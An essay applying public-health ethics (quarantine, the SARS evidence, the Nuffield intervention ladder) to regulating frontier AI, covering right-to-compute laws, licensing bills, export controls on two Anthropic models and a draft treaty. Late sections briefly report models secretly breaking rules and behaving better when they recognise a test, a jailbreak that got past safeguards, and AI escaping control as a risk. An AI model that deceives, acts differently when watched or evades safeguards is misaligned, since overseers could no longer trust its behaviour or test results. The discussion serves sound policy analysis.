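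Developers may object that a traveller on holiday helps nobody else, whereas they hope to help everyone. If the traveller were carrying medicine to a town that had run out, the trip would be much more likely to be proportionate. An officer would still want to know whether a healthy courier could take the medicine, or whether the town could wait a fortnight. Likewise, a developer's claim of necessity depends on whether narrow systems could provide the same benefits, and whether those benefits could wait.

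A developer who argues this way is reasoning like the health officer, who also burdens some people for the good of many. But the officer acts under a statute, answers to courts and does not profit from the quarantine. A developer who uses the same justification without these checks has, if anything, more reason to meet the conditions the officer must meet.

The developer's position is therefore more like the traveller's, but its argument is more like the officer's. Neither comparison fits if the model is harmless, because the developer is then like a healthy passenger and only the restriction needs defending. Arguing about defaults cannot establish how dangerous the model is.

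### Laws that build in the test for developers

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first US state law to use such a test to protect people who own or use computers, including AI developers. It requires government restrictions on computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The legislature based this requirement on the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. If computing is a fundamental right, Saghai's reason for exempting ordinary commerce from the test no longer applies.

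Montana's wording follows strict scrutiny, but its definition of a compelling interest oddly merges the importance of the government's aim with its choice of means. An interest counts as compelling only if it "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". If the definition is read literally, preventing mass death would not be a compelling interest when a milder rule could prevent it.

Permits and tests count as restrictions under the act, so a Montana licence for training runs would probably have to meet the act's standard. The act's examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud, protecting people from deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk is not among them, but the list is open-ended. The preamble also mentions concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. An earlier draft required a compelling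 interest "in public health or safety", which would have covered a catastrophe more clearly.

The act requires much less of those who create risk. Anyone who lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy, but may do so after putting the system into use. In the bill's title, legislators replaced a reference to shutdown capabilities with one to the policy requirement. Operators do not have to show that a safer way of running the facility would have been worse.

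ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) sets out the case for such laws. ALEC Action, an affiliate of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that publishes a model bill, argues that a right to compute "flips that burden onto the government" and directs regulators towards illegal conduct instead of the tool. That approach suits fraud, because a court can punish the offender and compensate the victims. It works poorly for irreversible harm, or for loss of control, where there may be no offender. A health officer acts before the plane takes off because punishing the traveller afterwards would not cure anyone infected on the flight.

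Similar bills made little progress in 2026. New Hampshire's House passed one in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026), and it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). The House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in January. LSSC, which opposes state limits on local government, identified bills in South Carolina and Virginia but did not list either as actively moving in late April (*State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, 2026). An Idaho measure failed to get out of committee (Gizmodo, *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US*).

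An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill would explicitly protect the development of AI systems as well as their use. It would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a statute requiring a licence for training runs.

The corresponding federal phrase comes from President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which commits the United States to sustaining its AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". It also directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy.

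The order sets no level of protection against catastrophe that a lighter rule would have to match, so the phrase only sounds like least infringement. The order says a national framework should protect children, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but its stated aim is dominance, and the least burdensome way to achieve dominance might include no rules about catastrophic risk. After the November elections, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any new AI law would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation.

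### Laws that build in the test for the public

Some laws place duties on developers to protect the public. In December 2025, New York enacted a law setting safety and reporting requirements for major frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025) describes it as the second such state law, after California's. A duty to manage and report a risk is weaker than a duty to show that the risk is necessary, because a developer can report a risk fully even when there was a safer way to achieve the same benefit.

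The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, goes further. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, if a model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control. Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards meet the standard.

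This definition is a proportionality test for the party that creates the risk. It weighs a model's risks against its benefits but does not compare the model with safer alternatives. In the earlier illustration, frontier AI would meet this standard even if narrow systems gave the same protection at less risk. The definition applies only to models that developers make available or use, so a company could finish a training run before anyone weighed the model's benefits against its risks.

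Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the block in federal court, so both acts would be open to review, the developer's by the government and the government's by a judge. As of mid-September 2026, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

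### Comparing whole arrangements

Testing the law and the training run separately can produce two verdicts with no known way to combine them. A two-sided test would compare arrangements, each consisting of a rule and what developers do under it. An arrangement would fail the necessity condition if another did better on at least one of benefit, risk from AI, and burden on developers, and no worse on the others.

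The table extends the earlier illustration, in which other dangers carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The figures are invented and are in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Other danger removed | Danger added by AI | Total danger left | Burden of the rule on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence, developers run the usual tests | 6 | 3 | 7 | None |
| No licence, developers skip those tests | 6 | 4 | 8 | None |
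| Licence with outside testing | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| Same licence plus useless paperwork | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Heavy |
| Ban on large runs, narrow systems only | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Heavy |

Skipping the tests fails, because running them brings the same benefit at less risk. The paperwork also fails, because the plain licence protects the public equally well and burdens developers less. Someone would have had to examine both the law and the training run to catch both failures.

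The remaining options are free training with the usual tests, the plain licence and the ban. The licence results in less total danger than the ban and burdens developers less. The ban therefore remains a candidate only for someone who thinks a danger that developers create is worse than an equal danger from disease or war, which is one way of applying the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Choosing between the licence and free training means deciding whether reducing total danger by one and a half points is worth a moderate burden on developers. That is a question of proportionality, and people who agree on every number in the table could still answer it differently.

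This method compares the arrangements with one another, so it doesn't need to treat either unrestricted training or a world without AI risk as the baseline. A default matters again when nobody can supply reliable numbers, as is now true for frontier AI, because the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

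## Ranking AI policy measures by how much they restrict

Officials who lack reliable numbers can still put their options in order, from those that interfere least with people to those that interfere most. The best-known ordering in public health is the intervention ladder that Byskov criticised. In Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ethical issues* (2007), its eight rungs are, from the bottom:

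1. Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, such as advice to walk more.
3. Enable choice, for example by building cycle lanes or helping smokers quit.
4. Change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles for commuting.
6. Impose disincentives, such as a tax on cigarettes.
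7. Restrict choice, for example by removing unhealthy ingredients from food.
8. Eliminate choice, for example by isolating patients with infectious diseases.

Each rung up the ladder needs a stronger justification, so detaining tuberculosis patients (the eighth rung) needs a much stronger one than paying them to finish their medication (the fifth).

The ladder is based on what the Council calls stewardship, the idea that a liberal state has a duty to look after people's important needs, individually and collectively. The state should reduce the risks people impose on one another and pay special attention to children and other vulnerable groups. It may step in if an industry fails to meet its obligations and puts the population's health at significant risk. Because of this duty, the Council holds that the state must also justify doing nothing. For example, a country without speed limits will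 have more road deaths.

The Council's necessity test requires the least intrusive means that still achieves "adequate effectiveness". Like Kass's rule, it does not require the milder measure to be equally effective.

### Critics of the ladder

Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, argues that the ladder conflicts with the Council's own view that liberty is one value among several. The ladder ranks policies only by how much they restrict liberty, which encourages officials to start by doing nothing and move to a more restrictive policy only when the last one fails. The public-health ethicist Ross Upshur had defended a similar rule, that officials should use more coercive methods only when less coercive ones have failed. Dawson objects that officials may already have good evidence that the less restrictive policies won't work. To reduce drinking, for example, shorter opening hours might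 be more effective than giving people information and fairer than a price rise, which falls hardest on the poor. According to Dawson, Britain's coalition government used the ladder to justify voluntary deals with industry.

The order of the rungs is also doubtful. Building a cycle lane restricts nobody, yet it sits on a higher rung than providing information. Dawson sees no clear reason why taxing tobacco should interfere with liberty more than paying smokers to quit. He also notes that monitoring an epidemic takes a lot of work and is quite different from doing nothing.

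In *A balanced intervention ladder*, Griffiths and West (2015) object to the assumption that people have the most autonomy when the state leaves them alone. They propose a two-sided ladder, on which a measure can either reduce autonomy or, as a cycle lane would, add to it.

The Council has since adapted the ladder. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ten years* (2017) judged that the original report was "not showing its age", but the seven-rung version for COVID-19 in Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Responding to public health threats* (2022) makes several changes. It separates active monitoring from doing nothing, which it calls "an active choice, rather than a default option". It also drops the incentive and disincentive rungs, and puts help with the cost of staying at home under making safe behaviour easier. The Council expects the most effective policy to combine several rungs.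 These changes meet some of Dawson's complaints, but the ladder still has only one side and still places measures that give people new options above information.

### A ladder for AI

A similar ladder for frontier AI would rank measures by how much they restrict developers:

1. **Incident reporting.** Developers must tell the government about serious safety failures, as New York's 2025 law requires.
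2. **Published safety frameworks.** Developers must publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, as California's 2025 law requires of the largest ones.
3. **Pre-release testing.** According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a US government centre test their models before release since 2024. Testing there is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 created another voluntary scheme, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which the commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* describes as longer than a whole product cycle.
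4. **Licensing.** A developer needs permission to train or release a model. Congress has created no such requirement, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now runs one in practice.
5. **Compute limits.** Nobody may use more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations.
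6. **An international halt.** Governments also ban the research that would make AI more capable within that limit, and enforce both bans worldwide. Scher and colleagues propose this too.

The order of these rungs is no more fixed than the order of the Council's. A compute limit far above anything developers plan would restrict nobody, and a licensing office that refused every application would amount to a ban. Measures on the lower rungs may also increase other people's freedom, because a hospital that can read a developer's safety plan is better able to choose which model to buy. On a two-sided ladder, that gain would count alongside the developer's loss of freedom.

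A measure's position on the ladder also does not indicate how effective it is. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford notes that smoke-free laws can do more good than health warnings, because a warning helps only people who act on it. Safeguards inside an AI model have the same advantage over a warning to its users.

Regulators can measure computation before training starts, but developers can get around a compute limit by staying just under the threshold, or by giving an existing model new abilities through further training that takes little computation. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls computation "a screen, not a definition of risk", and proposes combining the threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, which are less restrictive than a compute limit.

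### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect at once. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

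The government's order formally restricted one group's access to the model, but in practice it ended everyone's. It bound only one company, Anthropic, which said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Ranking policy measures by legal form, or by the number of developers under orders, would therefore overlook most of the people who lost access.

Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the technique it reviewed had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. If so, withdrawing these two models protected very little. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned of malicious uses.

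The James Madison Institute favours voluntary testing, a milder measure, but Anthropic had already tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch, and such tests can't deal with a jailbreak that someone discovers later. The government could instead have given Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check, or limited access to vetted organisations. It took the second option two weeks later, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, although Fable 5, the weaker model, stayed unavailable. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, so limited access may not have been safe enough on 12 June.

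The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so outsiders could not settle the question, and the withdrawal failed the public-justification condition, whatever its merits. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export-control statute as the likely basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. An essay for the Harvard Law Review suggests that the export rules do not easily fit the case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes officials for relying on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger.

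The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. An 18-day withdrawal may well burden a developer less than years of licensing, even though licensing leaves the developer more choice on any given day.

The terms of release emerged only at the end. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to find and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

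In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the broad launch waited until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat that makes the voluntary scheme voluntary in name only. It proposes a statutory power to restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, so it and the government disagree less about how restrictive the measure should be than about how officials should impose it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the framework for its voluntary scheme, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

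### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is the most restrictive AI policy measure in this ranking. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI will escape human control. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely.

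Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took at least four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades.

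Scher and colleagues consider the main plans that would be less burdensome and argue that each would fail. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A compute limit without a research ban would also become less effective over time. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after five years a developer within the limit could match a model that would take about 240 times the limit today. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

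They also don't think governments should wait for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. A mild policy now could therefore make a more intrusive one necessary later. This is a serious objection to moving up the ladder only after a milder measure fails, since that approach works only if the first failure is survivable.

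Scher and colleagues also reject the stricter plan of scrapping all existing AI chips. That would give other countries much more time to stop a state that broke the agreement, but people would lose the safe uses of today's AI. They admit that their compromise may not strike the best balance.

If the aim is to prevent superintelligence for as long as it remains dangerous, these arguments make a fairly strong case that the milder plans would be less effective. The case is weaker if the aim is to reduce the chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce that risk substantially, which leaves open whether the further reduction justifies decades more of restriction. They answer that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That figure comes from expert opinion. Their case for such a long halt also depends on the view that researchers will not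 soon learn how to make a superintelligent system pursue human interests, which they acknowledge they do not fully defend.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty could still begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grows. Under Upshur's rule, officials would adopt a stricter measure because a milder one had failed. Scher and colleagues already expect the early stages to be insufficient, but would start with them because governments will not yet accept more.

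### When a restriction should end

A ladder also leaves out how long a measure lasts and the conditions for lifting it. A five-year halt and a fifty-year halt are on the same rung. Health officers can release a tuberculosis patient from isolation once tests show the patient is no longer infectious, but no comparable test exists for AI. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over many years, an expert consensus that alignment methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

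In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties in a survey set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave. Finke argues that a condition for relaxing an AI agreement should above all track whether the danger has fallen. It should also leave states enough control over their own affairs that they don't break the agreement, and all states should be able to verify when the condition is met.

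These aims conflict. Everyone can verify that a fixed date has arrived, but the date isn't tied to the level of risk, and developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to race in the meantime. A council of experts could judge the risk itself, but governments may disagree with its judgment or resent letting it decide. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre.

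## What counts as evidence that a measure will work

Governments need to know whether such restrictions work when deciding whether to impose or lift them. Childress and colleagues' effectiveness condition is that an infringement "will probably protect public health".

That wording needs care when the measure is meant to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a licensing law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3 percent to 1 percent. The law would remove two thirds of the danger, even though it would probably not change the outcome, since there was a 97 percent chance of no catastrophe without it. The condition should therefore apply to the risk rather than the outcome. If p₀ is the chance of harm without a measure and p₁ is the chance with it, the measure is effective if the evidence makes it more likely than not that p₁ is lower than p₀ by a worthwhile amount. For someone who takes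 a risk to gain a benefit, the chance of the benefit has to rise by a worthwhile amount.

Evidence for a claim of this kind can meet any of three standards:

- Plausible mechanism: there is a causal account of how the measure could work, and no known fact rules it out.
- Probable benefit: the evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that the measure brings a worthwhile benefit.
- Demonstrated benefit: results were better with the measure than without it, and neither chance nor some other cause can explain the difference.

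Childress and colleagues require a measure to have a probable benefit. A plausible mechanism, which almost any proposal has, is not enough on its own. They do not require that the benefit be demonstrated, which officials facing a new disease can rarely do in time.

### Quarantine for SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a viral lung disease that spread from China to other countries in early 2003. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) reports more than 8,000 probable cases and 774 deaths. Doctors had no test, treatment or vaccine when it arrived, so health officials isolated the sick and quarantined their contacts.

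*SARS* (2004), by the Toronto officials Basrur, Yaffe and Henry, reports that the city identified more than 23,300 contacts and quarantined 13,374 of them, about 60 for each of its 224 SARS cases. Only 27 people refused and needed a legal order. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) gives a larger figure of 30,000, which counts everyone for whom officials recommended quarantine. According to *Public Health Measures to Control the Spread* (2004), health authorities elsewhere should expect to quarantine up to 100 contacts per case. Basrur and colleagues do not say how many of the 13,374 had SARS. In Ontario as a whole, only 65 of 332 probable and suspected patients were already in quarantine when their symptoms began.

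Beijing quarantined about 30,000 people during the 2003 SARS outbreak, or 12 per case. The CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) reports that 2.3 percent of those quarantined in one surveyed district developed SARS. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*, a review for the WHO (Bell 2004), gives 3.8 to 6.3 percent for the city. The CDC report estimates that Beijing could have quarantined about 66 percent fewer people by confining only those who had contact with a patient who was already ill.

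Taiwan quarantined 151,460 people, and 24 of them, or about one in 6,300, had laboratory-confirmed SARS. All 24 were among the 55,632 people quarantined as contacts or for similar reasons. The other 95,828 were travellers from affected areas, and Hsieh and colleagues found no confirmed cases among them. Bell reports 21 cases among quarantined travellers, but includes both suspected and probable cases.

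Quarantine usually works by keeping people away from others while they are infectious but do not yet feel ill. SARS patients became infectious only after their symptoms began, so quarantine could not help in that way. Hsieh and colleagues found an indirect benefit. Doctors diagnosed quarantined patients an average of 1.2 days after symptoms began, compared with 2.9 days for other patients, so hospitals could admit them sooner. But if early diagnosis was the main benefit, daily phone calls might have achieved it without confining anyone. Bell notes that several countries were still discussing whether close monitoring would have been enough.

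### Temperature screening at borders

Airports used infrared scanners to look for travellers with a fever. This was a plausible way to find SARS cases, because fever is a common symptom. According to Bell's figures, officials in Canada, Singapore, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan scanned 35.7 million arriving travellers and found no cases of SARS. In Beijing, officials checked 13.8 million people travelling in or out by air, rail or road. They found 5,097 with a fever, of whom 12 had probable SARS.

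Few infected travellers arrived, and scanners missed some of those who did. In a survey of 72 patients who had brought SARS into a country, 42 developed symptoms only after they arrived, so a scanner at the border could not have caught them. *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) likewise concluded that such screening may not be effective in controlling the disease.

Health notices, a milder measure than scanning, may have worked better. Officials in Thailand printed a million of them for arriving travellers and linked 24 suspected or probable SARS cases directly to the notices. Scanning may still have discouraged sick people from flying or reassured the public, but nobody had measured either effect. Bell advised that border checks should not draw staff away from finding and isolating patients inside the country.

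### The dispute over whether quarantine helped

Bell credits the defeat of SARS largely to isolation, quarantine of close contacts and infection control in hospitals. But governments introduced many measures at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of health for Ontario, argued in 2004 that Toronto's quarantine had been inefficient and ineffective.

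*Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario* (Bondy, Russell and colleagues, 2009) compares transmission from patients who were in quarantine when they fell ill with transmission from those who were not. The 65 patients in quarantine infected 4 people in the community, or 0.06 per patient. The other 267 infected 52, or 0.19 per patient. At those rates, quarantining 7.5 infected people would prevent one direct infection. But when Bondy and colleagues recalculated the margin of error with a method better suited to small samples, it was wide enough to include no effect.

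The figure of 7.5 includes only people who turned out to have SARS, and officials cannot identify them in advance. If 2.3 percent of quarantined people are infected, as in the Beijing district, officials must confine about 330 people to prevent one direct infection. At the infection rate among Taiwan's quarantined contacts, they must confine about 17,000. These figures are rough because they combine data from different places and ignore the later infections that each prevented case might have caused.

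Models give more favourable results. *The expected economic burden on the healthcare system because of quarantining patients* reports a model estimate that Taiwan's quarantine prevented about 461 infections and 62 deaths. Bondy estimated that quarantining 24 infected people would have prevented about three direct infections. A model can also include the chains of infection that follow from those, but its result depends on how far the modellers assume the disease would have spread. *Evidence from Cochrane systematic reviews for controlling the dissemination of COVID-19 infection* describes a 2020 Cochrane review of 29 studies of quarantine for SARS, COVID-19 and a related disease, 25 of which were modelling studies. The models showed a benefit, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

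Quarantining people who had been close to a sick patient probably helped, since some of them fell ill and quarantine sped up diagnosis. But the benefit has not been demonstrated, and may never be, because researchers cannot ethically assign people to quarantine at random. There was little evidence for Taiwan's quarantine of travellers beyond a plausible mechanism, and the results for entry scanning are evidence against even a modest benefit.

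### The SARS Commission and hospital workers

Ontario appointed a judge, Archie Campbell, to investigate its SARS outbreak, which infected 375 people, 169 of them health workers, and killed 44. The SARS Commission's *Recommendations* (2006) urge the province to adopt the precautionary principle that "action to reduce risk need not await scientific certainty".

The commission quoted a similar principle from an earlier inquiry into Canada's blood system and showed why it mattered with a dispute over masks during SARS. Infection-control experts believed that SARS spread mainly in large droplets, which fall to the ground within about a metre, so a surgical mask was usually enough. Worker-safety experts wanted staff to wear an N95 respirator, which filters out at least 95 percent of airborne particles, in case the virus also floated in the air. The commission declined to say who was right about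 transmission in *It's Not About the Mask*, a chapter of its final report, but held that hospitals should have protected their staff without waiting for an answer.

Hospital staff were a good case for this principle because they were clearly in danger and would themselves benefit from the protection, whereas quarantine burdens one person to protect another. An unnecessary respirator involves some expense, discomfort and a fit test, but these are minor compared with a fatal infection. The precaution is also easy to reverse. At Vancouver General Hospital, staff start with the highest level of protection for any unexplained respiratory illness and reduce it as the diagnosis becomes clearer.

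The scientific doubt, too, was much more about the danger than about the remedy. Nobody knew how often the SARS virus was airborne, but a well-fitted N95 would filter it when it was. Airport scanners were almost the reverse case, since everyone agreed that infected travellers were dangerous but it was unclear whether a scanner would find them. Doubt about a particular measure is a reason to look for a better one, whereas doubt about a danger affects every measure against it equally and so gives no reason to prefer one to another.

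The commission pointed to Vancouver as evidence that precaution works. *Coordinated Response to SARS, Vancouver, Canada* reports a total of 5 cases there, against 247 in Toronto, although both cities received infected travellers before the WHO's global alert. It suggests that better preparation "may account for" the difference. That is plausible, but with only two cities to compare, luck could have mattered a great deal. Bell notes that most SARS patients infected nobody, while a few infected many.

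Campbell's commission also wanted the principle written into all of Ontario's health and public-health statutes, where it would apply to quarantine as well as to respirators. Confining thousands of people is expensive, and someone who loses a job in quarantine may not get it back, so quarantine is much harder to call a reasonable step when the evidence is uncertain. Judges who review quarantine orders must decide how much uncertainty to accept.

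### Evidence that AI reduces catastrophic risk

Some developers justify the risks of frontier AI by claiming that it would protect people from other catastrophes. Demonstrated benefits of AI in science and medicine are relevant to that claim, but they don't establish it.

AI has produced real benefits. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The evidence is more tentative for rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a lung-scarring disease. In a trial published in 2025, with only 71 patients in four groups, those on the highest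 dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.

All three examples used specialised systems, so they are weak evidence that anyone needs a general one. General models can help with a much wider range of research, and their benefits may well be larger.

None of these results measures a change in the chance of a pandemic or a war. Finding more breast cancers saves lives but doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Designing vaccines faster might make a pandemic less likely, but design is only one step. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after months of trials and manufacturing. An AI that did the design in an hour would have saved only days. To save more time, it would have had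 to speed up the trials and manufacturing, or produce a vaccine before the outbreak that worked against many viruses.

Attackers may also gain from the same knowledge, and several developers added biological-weapons safeguards in 2025 because of this worry. A developer who claims that AI reduces pandemic risk therefore has to show that it helps defenders more than attackers.

So far the claim rests on a plausible mechanism. It would be unfair to demand a demonstrated reduction in catastrophes, which are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. But developers could measure earlier steps, as Hsieh and colleagues did with the time to diagnosis. They could test, for instance, whether health agencies with AI detect outbreaks sooner, or whether AI shortens the time from a virus's genome to an approved vaccine. Good results would strengthen the case for the benefit without anyone having to wait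 for a pandemic.

### Evidence that AI safety measures work

The evidence for AI safety measures has a similar gap. Some safeguards have reduced particular kinds of failure in tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters called constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on one of its models from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got through all eight levels.

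The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training reduced how often OpenAI's o3 model did this from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. If so, the reduction overstates how well the training works in ordinary use.

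These safeguards demonstrably affect test results. We can only infer that they also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, though the inference is reasonable for the filters, since someone who cannot get weapons advice from a model has to look elsewhere. The size of the reduction depends on how many dangerous users give up and how many find a jailbreak or another model. Testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch did not prevent the jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal.

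A law works only if it changes what developers do, so regulators must also justify expecting that change. Reporting rules and published safety plans could plausibly bring it about, because a developer that must disclose a failure has more reason to prevent it. The New York and California laws are recent, and the absence of catastrophes since they passed is not evidence that they work, because there were none before.

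Compulsory testing before release misses capabilities that a model does not display, just as temperature screening misses infected people who have no fever. A long record of passed tests would therefore not show that the tests work, any more than millions of negative scans showed that the scanners did. Unlike the scanners, though, tests have already led to action. The developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 did so because of test results.

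Limits on computation would reduce risk more directly than tests, because a model that nobody trains cannot escape control or help a terrorist. But governments might be unable to enforce the limits, and better algorithms might let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. On present evidence, strict limits would probably reduce the risk if the main AI powers enforced them. Whether they would do so depends on politics, so researchers cannot learn it by testing models.

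### Whether precaution lowers the standard

If neither developers nor regulators can offer much more than a plausible mechanism, the effectiveness condition seems to rule out both the risky model and the law against it. Supporters of precaution reply that protective measures should need less evidence. They argue that a plausible danger is enough to justify a respirator, whereas someone who endangers others for a speculative gain should have to show that the gain is probable. Their main reason is that an unnecessary precaution can be dropped later, while some harms are permanent.

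Part of this argument follows from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, e the chance that a measure prevents the harm if the danger is real, L the size of the harm and c the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when p × e × L is greater than c. Suppose L is 1,000 and e is one half. A respirator programme that costs 1 is justified if the danger has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being real, while a quarantine that costs 100 needs more than a 20 percent chance.

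This formula can count against protective measures as well as for them. A protective measure needs less evidence when its burdens are small compared with the harm, but may need a great deal when they are large. Likewise, a risky act needs stronger evidence of benefit as the possible harm grows, but little if the harm is slight.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks without proof of safety also forbids most precautions. Withholding a technology is one such precaution. If frontier AI would have cured a disease, delaying it would cause some deaths, which can't be reversed.

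Developers can also argue that frontier AI is itself a precaution against pandemics and war, and that if a plausible mechanism is enough to justify a respirator, it is enough to justify a model that could prevent the next pandemic. But a respirator does not add a new danger of the same size. Frontier AI might, like an experimental vaccine that could start its own epidemic. Anyone who accepts a plausible mechanism as evidence of AI's benefits must also accept one as evidence of its dangers, so precaution gives no reason to count only the benefits.

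The remaining question is how much extra testing must reduce the danger from AI to justify a delay. In the earlier illustration, frontier AI removes 6 points of other danger this century and adds 3 of its own. If the other dangers are spread evenly over the century, a one-year delay loses 0.06 points of protection. A year of extra testing is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than 2% (0.06 of the 3 points).

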